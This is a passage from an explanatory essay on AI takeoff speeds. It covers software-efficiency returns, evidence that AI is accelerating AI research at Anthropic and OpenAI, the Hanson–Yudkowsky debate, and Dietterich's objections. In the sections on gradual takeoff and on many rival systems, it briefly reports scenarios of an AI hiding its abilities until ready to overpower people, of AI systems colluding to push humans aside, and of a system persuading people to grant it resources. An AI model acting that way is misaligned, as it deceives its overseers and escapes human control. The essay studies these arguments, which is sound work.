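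dS/dt = c × S^(1−b) × L^a

S is the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent a is below one if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which is what the reader who distrusted a firm full of Avas was worried about. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S makes this easier to see:

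growth rate of S = c × L^a ÷ S^b

This is close to Bostrom's fraction, with research effort divided by rising difficulty, except that people can estimate a and b from data.

The ratio a/b, called the returns parameter r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. As long as people do the research, r only determines how fast a company has to hire to keep progress going. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L becomes proportional to S. Substituting S for L makes the growth rate proportional to S^(a−b). Each improvement therefore raises the growth rate if r is above one, meaning a is larger than b, and lowers it if r is below one.

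Each doubling of S then takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. Suppose a = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months:

| r | b | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 3 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 16 years | 1,023 years |

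With r = 2, successive doublings take 12 months, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, so in theory the software becomes infinitely good within that time.

Whether r is above one matters a great deal in the long run, but much less over the first few years. With r = 1.2, progress accelerates, but the first thousandfold gain still takes over six years, so people would have time to notice and respond. The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If a huge number of AI researchers started work at once and finished the first doubling in one month, every time in the table would be one-twelfth as long, and a thousandfold gain would take only ten months even with r = 1.

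No real series of doublings can continue without limit. In the r = 2 example, the twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours, and in that time the AI researchers would have to find an improvement, test it, train with it and put it to use. Software efficiency also has a ceiling, because a chip performs a limited number of operations per second and any given task needs some minimum number of them. As software approaches that ceiling, b rises and r falls below one.

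Even people who take the intelligence explosion seriously disagree about how far it could go. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the researcher James Tillman doubts one estimate that rests on "Chinchilla" scaling, a rule for dividing computing power between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Applied to brains, the rule implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's if it could learn for a million years.

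### Is r above one?

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. If efficiency doubled every nine months and cumulative effort doubled every twelve, r would be 12/9, or about 1.3. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the two rates using evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science, with the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They found that software efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, so r is probably above one. They therefore think the first systems able to fully automate AI research could create dramatically more advanced AI within months, without new chips.

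The estimate's main weakness is that it uses the number of researchers as a stand-in for all research input. The computing power used for experiments grew over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from their computers. If experiments mattered a lot, r is lower than the estimate suggests.

Tadepalli (2026) was less sure in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation GovAI. He drops the assumption that AI takes over research all at once. In his model, more capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks in AI research, and more efficient AI gets more out of each chip on the tasks it already does. Acceleration sustains itself only if both kinds of progress are fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. A very capable system that costs too much to run in large numbers would not be enough, nor would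 a cheap one that leaves a tenth of the work to people.

Tadepalli estimated both rates from recent trends. He found that capability is probably improving fast enough, but that efficiency is "on the knife-edge". When he ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible range, an explosion driven by software alone occurred in 49% of the runs. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all his other parameters combined. The 49% reflects how uncertain these estimates are, and a modest revision to one growth rate could raise or lower it substantially.

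That growth rate is hard to measure partly because it mixes different kinds of work. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using combinations of the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tried, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were small and the tests easy, so the proportions may differ at the leading companies. But if most of the gain comes from collecting and filtering data, automated researchers will have to be good at that too, and it is less obvious that they can do it by doing more thinking in a data centre. Davidson, however, has argued that a shortage of data would not stop an intelligence explosion.

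### Experiments need chips

Most objections to a software explosion rest on the fact that testing an idea in AI research requires training a model with it, which takes computing power. Better software can multiply the number of AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips, but they still have to share those chips for experiments.

Limited computing power for experiments could prevent an explosion in the growth equation. If labour and experiments count equally, √(L × E) replaces L, where E is the computing power available for experiments. When E is fixed, doubling labour raises research input by only 41%. The exponent on labour falls from 1 to 0.5, so the case with r = 2 becomes one with r = 1. The explosion that took 41 months becomes ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling every year.

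Eth and Davidson reply that E isn't fixed. Better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs in the past, so the same chips can run more experiments. If doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of experiments, E grows along with S. Then √(S × S) is S, and r is back at 2. The two sides can therefore accept the same equation and disagree only about whether the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the software improves.

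The reply is convincing for small experiments but weaker for ideas that help only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example: a new design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in one with 100,000 times the computing power. Researchers who can run only small experiments could easily discard such an idea. Past estimates of software progress may also overstate how fast software would improve with a fixed number of chips, because some of the past gains appeared only as the number of chips grew.

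Davidson accepts that this counts against a software explosion but expects the effect to be small. He thinks AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the figures much. He says he is guessing about how often they measure, and he wants them to publish the data.

In a stronger version of the objection, labour can't replace experiments at all. Once there are enough researchers to keep the chips busy, any more would just wait for chips. The square-root formula excludes this possibility by assuming that more labour can always make up for fewer experiments. That assumption probably holds for a doubling of the workforce, but it may well fail for a thousandfold increase, and an explosion would need it to hold at that scale.

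Training time causes a similar difficulty. If a new model takes three months to train, progress that depends on new models can't double every month. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs. But a company can use that gain to train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, and it can't get the full benefit of both.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

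Until 2025 and 2026, AI did very little AI research, so there was no direct evidence for or against these arguments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 with figures up to May, is the most detailed account of the change inside one laboratory.

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

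Its tests of research skill are more informative because successive models attempted the same task. In one, Claude has to maximize the speed of a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting program was, so they don't imply that real training runs will become 52 times faster, but the comparison between models is fair.

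In another test, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to research how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which was an open question. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, and the computing cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

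People are still better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, judging with knowledge of how the work had turned out, preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. But this sample included only human mistakes. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

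This is clear evidence of feedback, since AI systems are doing much of the work that produces their successors, but it isn't evidence of an explosion or even of a value for r. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, and Anthropic has found that human code review now slows the work down. It also says that research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. Anthropic uses this point to argue that machines can take over most of the work, but it equally supports the view that chips, rather than researchers, will determine how fast research advances.

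METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. On that estimate, Anthropic without AI would be improving its models at roughly 1.2 times its old pace.

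The estimated speedup is highly uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders also have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

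If the central estimate is right, METR found both feedback and acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and suggests that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation goes further than the data, because progress can speed up for a while just from AI taking over a growing share of the tasks, even if r is well below one. This gain ends when there are no more tasks to take over, and whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on r. A single doubling of pace while AI is still taking over tasks fits an r of 0.5 about as well as an r of 2.

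Later the same month OpenAI released a longer record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the best single guide to AI progress is how well a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. This is measured by loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Pachocki gave figures for OpenAI's models on the company's own unpublished code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

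Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

This measure accelerated strikingly, though the steep part covers less than a year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports some doubts about the data. OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. The set of test code is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thought this unlikely.

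A bigger reason for caution is that loss doesn't capture half of what has made models better. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the progress in those years came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. So a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast, because the nearly flat loss before 2026 makes progress in that period look slower than it was.

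Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of the improvement in models that anyone can download is not explained by lower loss. Among such models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast (range 35% to 75%) as it did among the best of them overall.

OpenAI's curve by itself is also not evidence for or against feedback, because loss can fall when a company trains a larger model, buys more chips, finds better data or has better ideas, and the ideas can come from people or from AI. Capability can also improve faster without feedback, as it did earlier when human researchers developed "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that three of its four measures of capability began to rise faster around the time that companies introduced these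 models. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, was less closely related to the new method and showed no change.

Pachocki thinks that AI may bring an "avalanche" of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. Testing this requires comparing how much computing power it takes to reach the same loss each year with how much of the research AI did. A further drop in loss would not confirm it if OpenAI also trained on far more chips. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That curve also falls over time, but r can't be estimated from it without knowing how much computing power was used.

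## Would one project outrun the rest of the world?

If AI speeds up AI research, the gains could spread to every developer or stay with the first project to achieve them. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011.

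Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than about whether the gains would spread beyond one project. Hanson had studied the jumps in economic growth that came with farming and industry. He thought another might come within a century and, over several years, raise the world's growth rate a hundredfold or a thousandfold. An economy that doubles every sixteen years would then double every two months or faster. But he expected the gains to spread through the whole economy, and latecomers to share in them as they had after the industrial revolution. Yudkowsky expected the jump to happen inside one AI system, within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He later added that his argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years. Hanson replied that if other people noticed the AI after the first year, they would have another year to destroy it.

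### The company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another, as when better computers help engineers design better computers. UberTool keeps these tools for its own toolmakers, who use them to make better ones until the company's costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked why people who wouldn't believe UberTool's plan should believe the same plan when the toolmaker is an AI.

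Hanson also pointed to the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, including at designing computer tools. His team built many of those tools, and in 1968 it showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had foreseen the most important technology of his time and had a skilled team working on the right feedback loop, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

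Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have taken over the world, but he attributed this to two limits on how much the team's tools could help it build better ones. First, the computer helped with typing and editing, while the hard thinking still happened in an unimproved brain. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into using the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would really be 2%. Second, nearly all the progress his team relied on came from outside. A group that produces 1% of the advances it uses, and becomes 50% more productive, speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would remove the first limit, and if it also did most of its own research and engineering, it would remove the second.

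This explains Engelbart's failure well, and it gives a fairly strict condition for a local takeoff. A project has to automate the thinking and also stop depending on everyone else for most of its progress. A company could do the first long before the second.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the factors that would decide how far one project could get ahead. According to Hanson, the winner of a technological race wins by more when success depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. The lead shrinks when ideas leak, when competitors follow common standards, or when they need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added the speed at which a project's output becomes its own input.

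### A few insights or a great deal of content

By December 2008 Hanson thought the dispute came down to the relative importance of architecture and content. An AI's architecture is its basic design, which is the hardest part to change piece by piece. Its content is everything modular it has accumulated, such as facts, skills and habits of attention. If AI improves mostly by gaining content, and developers share standards and trade what they have, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any project leaving the others behind. A local takeoff would need a long run of powerful architectural insights, each giving the system just enough extra ability to find the next.

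Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he called "nowhere near enough" for one project to outrun the world. The world has roughly ten billion people, so on his measure a system that started out equal to one person would need 33 or 34 doublings to match them all. Yudkowsky rejected the measure. He argued that four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human, though a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and that ten thousand researchers can't do in a year what a hundred could do in a century. If one better mind can replace a crowd of ordinary ones, a project would need far fewer doublings, but neither man had a way to work out how many.

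Yudkowsky also used the comparison with chimpanzees as his main evidence that a modest change in design can have enormous effects. Hanson thought the human advantage came from culture. Once language let people pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated, and chimpanzees couldn't copy it. On this account, people won by sharing many small discoveries, which fits Hanson's view, but one species took nearly everything, which is closer to the outcome Yudkowsky expected. The remaining question is whether rival AI projects are more like two human societies, which can copy each other, or like humans and chimpanzees.

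Yudkowsky thought AI projects would find it hard to copy each other's progress. Two AI programs that both see an apple form their own internal concepts of it, in effect written in different languages. In 2008 programmers could buy raw data for a new system, but almost nobody plugged in knowledge that another program had already learned. He expected improvements to a system's code to be just as hard to transfer between different designs, so they would stay with the project that made them. Hanson replied that every young technology comes in a confusing variety of forms and that most later converge on a standard. He thought visionaries were starting from scratch because academic research rewarded it, and that groups that shared their work would overtake them.

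Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. Hanson compared intelligence to the quality of New York City, which lies in thousands of small things. Yudkowsky thought it was more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job. The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards, with both sides losing votes to the undecided.

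Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He complained that Bostrom had written a long and thoughtful book about the consequences of a local takeoff but had hardly argued that one was likely. He asked why one small project would innovate faster than everyone else together, when the rest of the world was already innovating as hard as it could. If better software makes it easier to write better software, he argued, that should help people outside the project nearly as much as people inside. Secrecy would stop rivals from building on the project's discoveries, but the project would also lose the money it could have earned by selling them.

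This is the best question anyone asked in the debate, and Bostrom's book should have answered it more fully. But Hanson assumes that feedback works nearly as well outside the project, which is true only if outsiders have software nearly as good. UberTool had to choose between selling its tools and keeping them, but an AI company could sell a weaker version of its AI and use the best one for its own research. It could then earn money and keep much of its advantage.

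### What a single winner would mean for safety

If one system will soon be more powerful than everyone else, its goals will determine what happens to everyone, and its makers may get only one attempt. Yudkowsky concluded that safety was above all an unsolved mathematical problem. The system would have to start with the right goals and keep them while changing itself perhaps a billion times. He didn't think tests on a weak version could establish whether the strong version would be safe, because the strong version would be acting in very different circumstances.

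With many rivals of similar strength, mistakes are easier to correct and institutions matter more. Hanson separated the danger that the winners of a race would mistreat the losers from the danger that an AI would turn on its own makers. To reduce the first danger, he suggested that competing projects buy shares in one another or agree to exchange information. To reduce the second, he wanted developers to prove, perhaps by buying insurance, that they could pay for any harm their systems did. Insurers would have a reason to demand tests and slow a project down. He also warned that most people who took seriously a plan to build a world-ruling AI would see it as an act of war, even if the designers meant the AI to be kind.

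Yudkowsky did not think that having many rival AI systems would make people safe. The systems could leave humans behind by trading improvements that can't be installed in a biological brain, and might then agree to stop sharing the world with their slower human partners. Hanson expected the systems to keep sharing it, because they would need the same laws and property rights that protected humans to keep the peace with one another.

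In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains how the speed of takeoff affects what people should work on. If takeoff is sudden, the technical solution has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error on systems near human level. If it is gradual, there will be warnings and chances to experiment, and it makes more sense to build influence over governments and companies. Alexander also associates a sudden takeoff with a single actor in control and a gradual one with many. These usually go together, but in a gradual takeoff a company could still build a decisive lead over several years in full public view.

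### Slightly worse AI comes first

Hanson had expected the next great jump in growth to come from emulations, working copies of scanned human brains. Machine learning then advanced much faster than brain emulation, so his scenario lost much of its relevance, and Christiano became the leading defender of a gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. Since that AI will be only slightly worse, it will already transform the economy and the military balance. Similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is brilliant at it.

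Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, many times today's rate, so most people would find even this "slow" takeoff frantic. AI would also have large effects earlier than Yudkowsky expected. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

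Two of Yudkowsky's objections, as reported by Alexander, apply to the test more than to the claim. Regulators may keep useful AI out of the economy for years, as they have with self-driving cars, while research continues. An AI that wanted to overpower people might also hide its abilities until it was ready. In either case, output could grow at an ordinary rate right up to the end even if AI had improved smoothly, so the test could fail although the reasoning behind it was sound.

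Yudkowsky also doubted that progress would be smooth. He argued that the atomic bomb had no slightly weaker predecessor that destroyed slightly less of a city, and that evolution produced nothing much like technology until it produced humans. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill at science or engineering, so a small change could unlock a great deal of unused ability. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful and would find such a change early. Yudkowsky partly accepted the point about chimpanzees but still expected a fast takeoff. Alexander thought after reading the exchange that the comparison with evolution deserved little weight. That seems right, because it rests on a single transition, produced by a process that did not select for science or engineering.

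In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump in progress by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. Large jumps have been extremely rare in technology generally, and the group found no convincing reason to expect one in AI more than elsewhere, though it treats the question as open.

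Even smooth progress can produce a dominant project, because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If rivals always take six months to reach the leader's current level, a leader whose capability doubles every four years is 9% ahead. If capability doubles every year, the lead is 41%, and if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable as its nearest rival. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed in 2011 that a faster takeoff is more likely to be local if everything else stays at the same speed. But copying the leader is also engineering, so AI may speed it up too.

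### Research without a self-improving agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned the picture of a mind rewriting itself. He described AI research and development as many tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code, running tests and comparing results, that developers can automate one by one with specialised tools. As these tools improve, they help to produce better tools, and the process could approach full recursive self-improvement without any system that modifies itself or has long-term goals of its own.

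Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. Each service does a limited job, such as translating a text, and some services develop new ones. Together they could be superintelligent in the sense of being able to do any task very well. Agents that pursue goals would be one product among many, and by the time people could build a strongly self-modifying agent, they would no longer have much use for it. Drexler expected that human guidance wouldn't slow this process much, since people could decide what to build and check the results while the basic research ran fast. He also thought the services could do harm, for example by helping someone develop a dangerous agent or by giving more power to people who already meant harm.

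Drexler's account removes one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a local takeoff. If an improvement is a better testing tool instead of a change inside one mind, other developers can use it. But his "distributed" systems are distributed across tasks, and one company could own all the tools. A laboratory with a complete set of private research services would be a better-equipped UberTool, so it would still matter who could buy or copy those services.

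### The race in 2025 and 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and none has pulled far ahead. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. This is roughly the kind of race Hanson described. The leading systems have broadly similar designs and training methods, researchers move between companies, and published ideas spread quickly. The apple problem has also proved less serious than Yudkowsky thought. Two models still can't exchange their internal concepts directly, but developers can transfer much of what one has learned by training the other on text it wrote.

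The close race is weaker evidence about what happens next. Yudkowsky expected the decisive jump only once AI could do AI research at least about as well as people, and until recently it couldn't. A close race up to that point fits his view almost as well as Hanson's. The race does count against the idea that a project nobody has noticed could pull ahead. Yudkowsky had asked whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could outrun human society, and he guessed that a desktop computer of 2008 might be enough for a mind of roughly human ability. That may still be possible in principle, but companies have reached today's abilities with enormous data centres, in full view of investors, governments and one another.

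The need for capital doesn't clearly support either man's position. It makes each developer depend on chipmakers, power companies and paying customers, which was one of Hanson's reasons for expecting the gains to spread. But it also keeps out most possible competitors. A company that earns more from a better model can then buy more chips for the next one, which is the cumulative advantage on Hanson's list. The likely result is a handful of strong rivals, rather than one winner or the broad economy of traders that Hanson had in mind.

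Yudkowsky was right about generality. He thought nobody could build an AI that did human-quality biology research, say, without also building one that could learn many other jobs. Today a single model writes software, proves theorems and drafts contracts. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand, and he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Developers have since made much progress by doing something very similar. But their data is mostly human writing, so Hanson was right that AI would have to inherit much of what people already know. He was less accurate about timing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the current boom looked much like earlier ones.

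In 2008 Yudkowsky also described a scenario that he thought unlikely and said would count against him "to some degree". In it, programmers with only a partial understanding of intelligence build a mind that already uses huge amounts of hardware and can't improve itself, then push it fairly smoothly up to average human ability. This describes the years up to about 2025 well. In a written discussion in September 2021, he acknowledged that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson, and he took this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than his confident predictions. That is fair as far as speed goes, but the progress came largely from computing power and data, which several companies could buy, and much less from the private insights that his local takeoff needed.

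Christiano's broad picture has held up well. Anthropic's records show that AI moderately useful for AI research arrived before AI that could do all of it. His economic test is still undecided, because the world economy is nowhere near doubling in four years. Drexler was right that developers would automate research task by task, with people choosing the goals and checking the results. But he was wrong to think that general-purpose agents would offer little value beyond separate services, since the laboratories now use such agents for much of this work.

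The leading laboratories keep some of their strongest models for internal use, which is the most serious challenge to Hanson's view. In 2011 he argued that companies try to keep secrets and mostly fail, and Yudkowsky replied that the US National Security Agency succeeds. A private model gives its owner better research help than any customer can buy, and comparisons of public models may therefore understate the leader's advantage. But if every leading laboratory keeps such models, none of them necessarily gains on the others.

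How the gap changes over time would be better evidence than its size today. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead and uses a private AI to double its pace, while its rivals stay at the old pace. A year later it will be eighteen months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace. If everyone's pace doubles, the lead stays at six months by that measure, and the rivals can cover it in three. So far it looks more likely that everyone is speeding up. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall much faster in 2026. But these are different measures covering only a few months, and both companies have reasons to withhold the most revealing figures.

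## What did AI researchers say against it in the mid-2010s?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly for readers who already took the subject seriously. After Bostrom's book reached a wider audience, established AI researchers began to respond publicly. The most precise objection came from Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University who was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society.

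As Dietterich (2015) complained in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, people wrote as if AI researchers were handling "Smartonium", a substance that explodes when too much of it is in one place. He thought an explosion could not happen by accident. Someone would have to build a system that could repeat four steps:

1. Run experiments on the world, since otherwise it can't get beyond what people already know.
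2. Discover new simplifying structure, meaning regularities that let a computer skip most of the work in a hard problem.
3. Design and build new algorithms and computing devices that exploit this structure.
4. Give the new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can go through all four steps themselves.

Dietterich expected great benefits from machines that experiment, discover and design, and saw a danger of a chain reaction only if people also gave them autonomy and resources. Nearly all the "offspring" such a system created would fail, as most new software does at first, but with enough attempts he couldn't rule out an explosion. He didn't count on discoveries running out, because few engineers believe their field has reached its limits. He thought government rules on machines designing new algorithms would be hard to enforce, so he wanted people to limit the resources a new system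 gets. He called this easy, since engineers do it whenever they test a device. He said the idea that a devious system might talk people into giving it more resources made "great science fiction".

His list is more useful than Good's single sentence because outsiders can look for each step. In 2015 he knew of automated scientists and programs that designed algorithms, but not of any system that had given autonomy to systems it had created.

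AI systems now do much more of the experimenting and designing. For a system that studies AI, the "world" is largely a data centre, where the Claude agents that worked on supervising stronger models ran their own experiments. Dietterich also wrote that almost nobody was using AI to design new algorithms. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic now describes AI systems as increasingly building the next version of themselves. The design stage, which Dietterich saw as a possible control point, has therefore become much harder to regulate, because a government would have to regulate how the leading laboratories write most of their software.

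### Hard problems and faster machines

Dietterich's discovery step depends on his claim that virtually all interesting reasoning problems are NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one.

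Dietterich took NP-hardness to mean that the computation needed to solve a problem grows exponentially with its size. If so, a more powerful computer helps little. The table compares three rates of growth for a problem of size n = 10,000.

| Number of steps | Steps at n = 10,000 | Largest problem a machine a million times faster solves in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n (exponential) | A number with 3,011 digits | n = 10,020 |
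| 2^√n (subexponential) | About 10^30 | n ≈ 14,400 |
| n³ (polynomial) | 10^12 | n = 1,000,000 |

If the time needed to solve a problem doubles with each unit added to its size, a machine that is a million times faster can handle problems only about twenty units larger. Dietterich therefore thought that an intelligence explosion would need a steady supply of new structure, not just more computing power.

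Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had a similar doubt. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes him suggesting that AI research might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence might face the same wall. Computers might then become as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but not superintelligent. He thought such a wall could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, aren't superintelligent. But these animals show only that a bigger brain isn't enough, which most believers in an explosion would accept. Bengio called all of this informed guessing. He later became one of the best-known scientists to warn about losing control of AI.

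### What changed in October 2026

NP-hardness doesn't imply that a problem takes exponential time to solve. To get from NP-hardness to exponential time, Dietterich needed something like the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis is that there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables. Most complexity theorists assumed this was true, but nobody had proved it. Dietterich doesn't name the hypothesis in his essay, but he allows for an explosion if "our current understanding of computational complexity is incorrect".

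It was wrong on that point. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-discovered algorithm that solves 3-SAT in subexponential time, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the core idea to an internal Claude model, which found it on 16 October with no human input.

A subexponential algorithm can still be slow. Its exponent must grow more slowly than n, but the difference can be slight, and the number of steps can still exceed n³, n¹⁰⁰ or any other fixed power. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's exponent as roughly n × log log n ÷ √(log n), times a constant. Leaving the constant aside and using base-2 logarithms, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2^256, or about 10^77 variables. The actual algorithm needs even larger inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed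 refutation of ETH*, found that even the faster version tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm offers no speedup on any input that fits in a computer.

It also covers only one family of problems. The best known method for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of n cities, still takes about 2^n steps. Rewriting the problem as 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

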